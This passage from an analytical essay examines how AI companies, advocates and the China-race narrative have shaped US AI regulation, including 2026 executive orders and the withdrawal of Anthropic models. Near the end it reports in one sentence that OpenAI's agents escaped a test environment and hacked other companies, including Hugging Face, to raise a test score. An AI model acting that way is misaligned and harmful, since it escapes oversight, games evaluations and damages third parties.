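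Most of the dockets have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not test whether citations changed the rules. Research on other subjects suggests that even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence of the comment's influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

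### Influence outside the public record

A docket contains nothing about a private dinner, a phone call to a White House official or a job offer to a regulator. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, tried to learn about such channels through 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They counted how many interviews identified each channel of industry influence:

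- agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider (15)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- influence over academics (10)
- managing the information that officials receive (9)
- the deference that officials give to high-status people and companies (7)
- influence over the media (7)

The ranking shows how often experts named a channel, not how well it works. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so some may have named one they would not have thought of themselves. Only two interviews were with current or former employees of Congress, and none were with current employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI. Six were with American advocacy groups, think tanks or foundations, which compete with industry for officials' attention. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which Open Philanthropy has funded.

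Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all, the opposite of what David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, either outcome can be capture. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, especially those that serve the interests of the company making them.

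If the experts are right about agenda-setting, Leach and Tran et al. may both be right about the industry. A company gains something valuable when it persuades a committee to ask how America can keep its lead, even if it cites no studies. But the three papers are not fully independent. Tran et al. cite Leach for the claim that industry has an enormous advantage in congressional testimony, so the two papers count as only one source for that claim.

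### Bail, job interviews and insurance

Congress seldom passes laws on AI, but state legislatures have passed some that researchers can study. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey of state legislators with studies of four laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

The survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, fits poorly with Leach's account of lawmakers who put AI's promise ahead of its harms. In it, 73% of the legislators who responded chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Republicans did so almost as often as Democrats. The parties differed more over whom to listen to, with Republicans ranking private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups. However, only about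 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and those who answer a survey about AI may be unusually worried about it.

The Idaho case concerned software that predicts whether a defendant will return to court or commit another crime if released before trial. Such software could help replace cash bail. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, was one of the bill's strongest supporters. His industry stood to lose business to the software.

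Opponents replied that the racial bias was speculative and that cash bail was itself unfair to the poor. The bill's supporters then emphasised the tools' secrecy more. Clayton criticised "black box technology" and called transparency the heart of the bill. In closing, Chaney said, "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." Legislators removed the requirement about bias, kept public access to the tools' documents and data, and passed the bill unanimously.

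The framing and the wording of the law clearly changed together here. The case also resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, because people worried about unfair algorithms and a bail industry worried about its income supported the same bill. But it isn't clear that the bail industry caused the change. Chaney was already sponsoring the bill, and the pressure to drop the bias requirement came from its opponents.

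In Illinois and Colorado, the problem a bill addressed and the remedy it proposed strongly affected its support. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, although ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes. But the law left insurers to test themselves and report the results, and it had no means of enforcement.

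In 2022, a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support than an earlier bill on insurance. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on the facial recognition bill, but none had testified on the insurance bill. Their testimony may have reassured Republicans, but the difference in support could also reflect the bills' different subjects and the fact that the facial recognition bill restricted police and schools rather than an industry.

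All four cases are laws that passed. Lobbyists may have their greatest success when they keep a bill from reaching a vote, and a study of enacted laws leaves those bills out. The four cases therefore probably understate industry's influence in these states.

### Why shared wording is weak evidence of persuasion

In these records, lawmakers and lobbyists use some of the same words. This overlap doesn't prove that the lobbyists persuaded the lawmakers, because it could have several other causes.

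A lawmaker who repeats a witness's phrase may have held the view first. Committee staff choose many of the witnesses, so a senator who already thinks AI is unstoppable may invite somebody who will say so. Lawmakers can also influence what witnesses say, if a company learns which phrases a committee likes and puts them in its testimony. Or the lawmaker and the witness may both have taken the words from somewhere else, since "black box" and "the genie is out of the bottle" were common expressions long before anybody testified about AI.

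Lawmakers also borrow from each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes nine Democratic state legislators who share and adapt bill language in a private chat. A researcher who found the same clause in bills from California, New York and Vermont might suspect that a lobbyist wrote it, even if one legislator had sent it to the others. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who founded the group, told Axios that lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". If so, looking for matching language across states could also miss lobbyists' influence.

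Finally, a lawmaker may copy words without changing their mind. For example, a busy office may accept a company's draft definition of "frontier model" because writing a new one would take a week. The company has then influenced the text, and may profit from it, even if the lawmaker already supported the bill.

A senator's use of a common phrase is weak evidence that a lobbyist persuaded them. Suppose 30% of senators whom a lobbyist had persuaded would use the genie metaphor, and 20% of other senators would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so hearing a senator use the metaphor would raise the probability that the lobbyist had persuaded them from, say, 50% to only 60%. If a bill instead contained an unusual definition from a lobbyist's draft, with the same mistake in a cross-reference, that would be strong evidence that somebody copied the draft, because almost nobody would produce the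 same text by chance. It would still be weak evidence that the draft changed anyone's opinion.

A search for shared text would also miss advice that leads lawmakers to cut part of a bill. Bores and a co-sponsor, for example, removed a section on outside audits from New York's AI safety bill, partly because other members of the chat feared that a weak version would become the most any state could pass.

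Changes over time would be better evidence. If a senator opposed licensing in March, met a developer in April and supported licensing in May, while similar colleagues who had no meeting stayed opposed, it would be reasonable to guess that the developer persuaded the senator. That guess would be more convincing if the new position annoyed the senator's donors or party. In the Idaho case, early drafts of the bill or messages between Chaney and Clayton might show which of them first proposed to stress the black box, and whether the other needed persuading.

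## Cases in which competition with China was used to argue about regulation

American companies and officials have invoked competition with China in disputes over privacy, chip sales, safety tests, copyright and government access to new AI models. Because these disputes have dates, readers can check who used the argument before a decision, what they wanted and whether they got it. Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote Transformer's article on the race narrative and co-wrote an academic paper on how the industry has used it, collected most of the early cases. Liu chose cases in which somebody had used the narrative, so these cases can't show how often companies got what they wanted without mentioning China.

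### Facebook and the threat of a break-up

In April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about a leak of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Senators from both parties favoured tighter privacy rules, and some raised the possibility of breaking up the company (Fortune, 2018). Zuckerberg told them that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He had also prepared to answer that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to photographs of his notes quoted in Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*.

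The notes are good evidence of strategic framing, because Zuckerberg had the point about China ready as a defence against one policy, but they are not evidence that he disbelieved it. Liu presents him as arguing against limits on facial recognition, but the fuller quotation in VentureBeat is milder. He accepted that companies should get "special consent" for such features, and added that American firms still needed room to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors".

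Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years, and Facebook was not broken up. The China argument probably explains little of this. Congress had also failed to pass such a law before the hearing, and later attempts stalled over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. Senators from both parties told reporters after the hearing that Zuckerberg had disappointed them.

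### A commission's report and the chip controls

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of that equipment and of advanced chips to China.

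The policy resembled the earlier report, but the report need not have persuaded anyone. Liu cites a WIRED investigation that traced the controls to a few officials who had previously worked together, several of them at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. If people who held this view of China helped to write the report and then took jobs in the White House, the president's choice of staff explains the policy at least as well as the report does. The commission had much less success with funding. The Pentagon's AI request a little more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, far short of a fivefold rise.

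Liu thinks that concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as people, was part of the motive for the controls. It is doubtful that this was a main cause, because the controls came a month before ChatGPT, and Liu says senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing China's use of chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and an official could have all of those worries without expecting AGI.

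The controls also reduced American chipmakers' sales and cut Nvidia off from Chinese customers. This suggests that the narrative about competition with China did not exist only to enrich technology companies, even though industry insiders made up much of the commission and its spending proposals would have benefited them.

### California's testing bill and the ban on state laws

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The assembly and state senate passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

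The campaign therefore failed to persuade the audience it had named, but it got the result it wanted when Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He did not base the veto on China, though he may have heard that argument in private. He also had a more obvious reason for caution, since many of the companies that would have had to comply are in California.

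Opponents of state regulation took the same argument to Washington the next year. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban gave the same warning, as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

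### OpenAI's requests

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed the president had been right to revoke the order. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it the previous summer. Trump then ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House asked for comments.

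OpenAI's comments, dated 13 March 2025, mention China more than 30 times and connect every proposal to it. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and a voluntary partnership with federal agencies in place of state rules. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Each of these policies would have benefited OpenAI financially even if China had no AI industry. Because OpenAI gave the same reason for every proposal, its comments don't help officials decide which one would matter most in a contest with China.

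The July plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure, pressure against state AI rules and more government purchases of AI. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, though the plan did not address copyright.

But the administration had used this language first. Trump's January order set the aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted those words approvingly in its comments. Anthropic, the developer best known for warning about AI, supported the effort to strengthen American "dominance" and asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Companies that want something from an administration will naturally describe it in the administration's terms. The comments are better evidence that firms had learned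 what Trump's officials wanted to hear than that they had shaped the officials' views.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

Reporters have reconstructed one decision almost hour by hour. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let only selected partners use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then about to leave the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models the way regulators license drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media.

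The draft order was much milder. It would let developers choose to give national-security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Officials had specified in the text that nothing in it created a mandatory licence, AFP reported in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the scheme, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives present, and some were already travelling to Washington.

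Sacks had left his White House post in March but was still advising Trump. Three officials briefed him on the draft order, and he indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday, he began to object that the voluntary reviews might become compulsory in practice and that a later administration could abuse them. On Thursday morning he called Trump without warning White House staff. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* takes these details from the *Washington Post* and Politico. Sacks reportedly also told Trump that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China.

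The *Post* reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump, and that the three of them together persuaded him not to sign. Musk called this false. He wrote, "I still don't know what was in that executive order", and added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's conversation with Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which is consistent with either account. Semafor's sources said Musk and others acted less directly, by winning over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That could be true even if Musk did not speak to Trump before the decision, but not if he knew nothing about the order's contents.

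Trump explained the cancellation by saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

Twelve days later Trump signed a very similar order with no ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that models were getting more powerful and that the White House could not delay forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump agreed that night because he thought enough of the industry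 would accept 30 days.

The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The maximum period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary was added to the consultations, above the head of the federal standards institute. CyberScoop reported that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer". Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credits Sacks with pushing for the wording against mandatory licensing. The May draft already contained that wording, so if he did push for it, he either did so before that draft or sought something it already included.

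The cut may also be smaller than it looks. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although most news reports describe them as ending at public release. If the public gets the model a month after those partners, the government will have seen it 60 days before the public. In any case, five of the leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out.

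### What changed Trump's mind

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes from the episode that technology executives have an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. This claim is about access, and could be true even if what the executives said about China made no difference. Several explanations fit the cancellation, but some fit the signing less well.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
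|---|---|---|
| The race with China | Sacks reportedly raised it, and Trump repeated it the same day | The rivalry was no different 12 days later, when Trump signed |
| Dislike of regulation | Axios' source, and a later report that Trump was "not keen" on the first order | He signed an order that kept most of what was in the first |
| Fear that reviews would become compulsory | Sacks's reported objection on Wednesday night | The signed order has the same safeguard as the draft, and no stronger one |
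| The length of the reviews | Companies lobbied for 14 days, and the order came back with 30 | Sacks had seemed willing to accept 90 |
| Disputes between agencies | Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury all wanted a leading role | The Treasury kept its role in the final order |

Competition with China explains both decisions only if Trump believed that a 90-day wait endangered the American lead and a 30-day wait did not. There is some case for that belief. If the best Chinese models are six months behind and American developers hold back every model for the full period, a 90-day wait would use up half of the lead in released products, and a 30-day wait would use up a sixth. But developers could keep improving a model and using it internally during the review, and any company worried about falling behind could decline to take part.

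Trump's explanation is only weak evidence that the race with China persuaded him, because he mentions America's lead over China so often when he talks about AI. Suppose he would mention it after 95% of decisions in which the race had persuaded him, and after 85% of those in which something else had. Hearing him mention it would then raise an even chance that the race persuaded him to only about 53%. The narrative may well have helped to delay the order and shorten the reviews, but Sacks might have got the same result by talking only about licensing.

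TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) cites Politico as reporting that one group of White House staff already favoured light regulation so that the industry could compete with China. Sacks's argument therefore had existing support inside the White House. Bessent apparently drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry. He had been waiting for the administration to settle its own policy before exploring a similar framework with Beijing, so the order was also a step towards talks with China, even though it supposedly threatened America's lead.

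In September, Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all asked for an AI slowdown. If Trump had been repeating what technology executives told him, his view should have softened. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he answered two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology and said that the country was "leading by a lot". This suggests that the view is his own by now, wherever he first got it. The evidence is weaker because he still had prominent executives on his side, as Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were playing down the danger. A large lead is also an odd reason to refuse any delay, since a country that is far ahead can delay with the least risk of losing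 its lead.

### Opposite chip policies from the same race

The race narrative seems to have the least effect on chip export policy, where nearly everyone uses it. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if allowed to build powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies scale up quickly while denying their rivals the best chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. Under this plan, winning means reaching very powerful AI first, and every chip sold to a Chinese developer makes that harder.

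Sacks says that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning the chips, software and standards that other countries build on. He would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Huang's company takes the same position. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who agrees with Krishnan has much less reason to keep chips from China, because they don't expect either country to reach AGI soon and think market share matters more.

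The United States moved from restricting chip exports towards allowing them, but the narrative of rivalry with China persisted. The Biden administration restricted exports to stay ahead of China. The Trump administration authorised exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, while Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) and many others continued to describe chips as weapons in a great-power rivalry. Phenomenal World (2025) links the change to American technology companies that had exhausted the profits available under restrictions and were looking for foreign markets.

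A narrative that both sides of a dispute accept can't explain which side wins. The outcome here more likely depended on who held office, what they believed about AGI and which companies they listened to. The narrative may still have mattered by making it hard to argue that chip sales should depend on something other than beating China, such as human rights or the risk of an accident.

### The argument that industry sold the race

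*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, argues that technology companies have used the race narrative to advance a broad agenda that includes export controls, military contracts and weaker regulation, and that the narrative misrepresents what China is doing. It adds that the narrative could become self-fulfilling if each country speeds up because it believes the other is doing so. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that talk of an arms race wins American AI firms the patronage of their own government and possibly of others.

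Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Hashim edits Transformer. Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. People who fear a catastrophe have an obvious reason to attack a narrative that their opponents use against safety rules. However, the same foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which Liu includes among the institutions that spread the race narrative in the Biden years, so its funding does not explain the paper's conclusions very well.

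*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, criticizes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri teaches law at Peking University and has affiliations at Yale and in Singapore. He finds this belief in Beijing as well as in America, which counts against any suspicion that he wants America to slow down because he works at a Chinese state university. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a measure by which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

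The two papers show convincingly that companies repeatedly invoked China to argue for policies that would have profited them. They are less convincing about whether this argument influenced policy. Abiri calls the link between AI leadership and national security "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", but the California legislature resisted it in 2024 and so did 99 senators in 2025. His Chinese example is also weak evidence of influence. Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, but it may have done so to compete in the AI race or simply to help a domestic industry grow. It also kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

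### Evidence that the competition is real

The shrinking gap is also one of the best pieces of evidence for the other side. If Chinese developers nearly caught up in 13 months, officials could have concluded without help from lobbyists that China was a serious competitor. Abiri thinks a lead that disappears so quickly is not worth sacrificing safety for, but someone more worried about China could answer that a small lead is the easiest to lose.

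Chinese leaders have described AI in much the same terms as American leaders have. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers. These statements may also be strategic framing, aimed at officials who control budgets, but American defence planners could read them and would have been negligent to ignore them.

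Some of the evidence about the rivalry comes from actions, including American export controls. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, a supporter of the controls pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had said "money has never been the problem for us" and complained that the problem was bans on advanced chips. That suggests the controls hurt a company that was trying hard to compete. Critics reply that the controls also pushed Chinese firms to innovate, and both effects are possible at once. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as reinforcing each other, and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. On that account, the rivalry is real but has become partly a product of the policies.

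Officials could therefore have supported faster development or chip controls for reasons that had nothing to do with Silicon Valley's campaign. A critic can't infer from a hawkish policy that a company gave officials the idea, though companies may still have exploited the rivalry.

### Whether China is racing towards general AI

The claim that the US and China are racing to build AGI first is narrower than the claim that they compete in AI. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which only makes sense if being second would be disastrous. Altman had already told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had such a project. Liu argues that Beijing has a different goal. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China promised only to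 "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" in the five-year plan it released in March 2026. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body to act in the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they fear an American sprint could change that. An article in The Wire China gives the same reading of China's intentions.

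This is probably the better reading of the public evidence, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Low spending is also ambiguous, because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips will spend less whatever it wants to build. If the export controls work, they therefore make China look less interested in AGI than it is.

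China's intentions may also matter less than how closely its companies follow American ones. An essay from Australia's Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and well placed to catch up soon after an American breakthrough, but denies that there is any finish line. If that is right, the Manhattan Project proposal is a mistake even though the rivalry is real. Sacks's argument would still hold, because it is about whose technology the world uses. Amodei's argument for strict chip controls depends more on whether China intends to be first, though he could say that China's ability to build dangerous AI is enough to justify them.

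The United States has misjudged a rival's progress before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Air Force and its suppliers stood to gain from fears of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Many who warned of the gap believed in it, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting about Soviet production. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had, although the Soviet Union was still a real threat.

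Satellites could settle that dispute because missiles need launch sites. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of what a model can do are often unreliable. But a state-led attempt to build AGI would still need an enormous amount of computing power in few hands. An intelligence agency could look for a move to centralise computing power by tracking chip purchases, electricity use and data centre construction. Liu reports no concerted move of this kind by the Chinese government.

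## Cases in which warnings of catastrophe were used to argue about regulation

People who argued from competition with China often got what they wanted when governments did nothing, and it is hard to say why a government did not act. People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually want a new rule, agency or treaty, so it is easier to see when they fail. Since 2023 they have failed many times and succeeded a few times, with measures that governments had partly prepared before the warnings.

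### Three warnings in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, set safety standards and revoke the licences of companies that broke those standards. OpenAI was lobbying for a lighter EU AI Act around the same time.

Congress did not create the agency Altman asked for. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in an outline for a law, but it went no further. Altman may have had little influence even on the outline. Senator Michael Bennet had proposed a commission to regulate digital platforms a year before the hearing. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the industry, also asked for an agency at the hearing, while IBM's witness opposed one.

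Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement named no policy, which is probably why so many rivals could sign it. It also means that nobody can check whether governments followed it.

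Eight days after the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. But his government had already set aside £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced models, and he had met privately with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May. If the heads of the laboratories influenced him, that meeting may have had more effect than the statement.

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no binding rules, and Sunak had said beforehand that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced one of its own.

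Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used. That threshold is a sign of influence by people worried about future models, because anyone concerned only with discrimination by existing software would have had no reason to choose it. The rest of the order dealt largely with privacy, jobs and civil rights, which officials had been working on since before ChatGPT was released. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI in it had also given the president more to worry about.

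President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued. The two institutes continued under new names without the word "safety", and the Commerce Department's testing of new models grew out of the American institute. A government body that can examine models is probably the most durable result of the 2023 warnings.

### Advisers paid by a foundation

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico later reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's executive order on AI.

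Critics accuse a few donors with unusual beliefs of buying a place inside government. They say the advisers drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, and that strict licensing would have benefited OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation had given money to OpenAI, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon's defenders reply that Congress badly lacks technical staff, that offices choose their own fellows and that donors do not tell fellows what to recommend. RAND replies that officials wanted its expertise. These replies address the suspicion that donors give orders, but donors may not need to give orders to have influence. People who fear a catastrophe are more likely to study AI policy and apply for fellowships, so even a programme that picks the best applicants could fill offices with people who share its funder's worries.

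Zelizer's experiments suggest this channel may matter, because a legislative staffer won support for bills where an outside advocate had no detectable effect. The same reasoning applies to industry, since Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. An objection in principle to one arrangement therefore applies to the other.

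The reporting threshold is the best candidate for a policy that these advisers influenced, since few people in government could have written it without help. They had much less success with legislation, as Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in those years.

### Amodei asks for a power to block models

Until 2026, Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures or report incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that he thought stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. He also admits to a political calculation, writing that disclosure rules and chip controls were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

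This is strategic framing by Amodei's own account, and it shows why a speaker's requests don't directly reveal their beliefs. Amodei could have held the same fears throughout and asked for more as lawmakers became more willing to listen, though a critic who sees Anthropic's demands grow each year may suspect the company of inventing new dangers.

The essay came out on 10 June. Amodei argued that Mythos, the model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, had settled the question of whether AI was strategically important. He proposed to treat the most capable models like aircraft:

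- An outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research.
- The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of those four risks and with protection against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to guard their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

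Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's recent order on voluntary testing to go further, and that Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) calls for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and would then need tougher rules than those proposed.

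### Two models withdrawn

Two days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates their return to 1 July. According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), the restriction concerned foreign access, but Anthropic suspended the models entirely to comply.

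Amodei probably did not persuade the government to issue the order. Officials would probably have needed more than two days to prepare it, and it had little in common with his proposal. He wanted outside tests and a power that Congress had limited to four risks, while Commerce used a power it already had over exports. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the summer's restrictions as having few rules and little transparency.

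The treatment of OpenAI is better evidence of why officials acted. They made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because they found capabilities similar to those that had triggered the action against Anthropic. This suggests that they were reacting more to what the models could do than to what Amodei had written.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April with jolting the administration into the role of gatekeeper, and the announcement probably did contribute. But it was both a warning and a demonstration, so we can't tell from it what a warning alone would have done.

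Politics may also have played a part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Anthropic lost both models while OpenAI only had to stagger a release. Officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly out of hostility, or they may have found a gentler procedure by the time they dealt with OpenAI.

### A petition and a quarrel

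On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test. A week later, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people soon signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement did not commit signatories to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

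Despite the number of signatures, the petition is better evidence of what the companies' leaders were willing to have said in public than of what AI workers believe. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and employees take little risk by signing something that their company helped to write.

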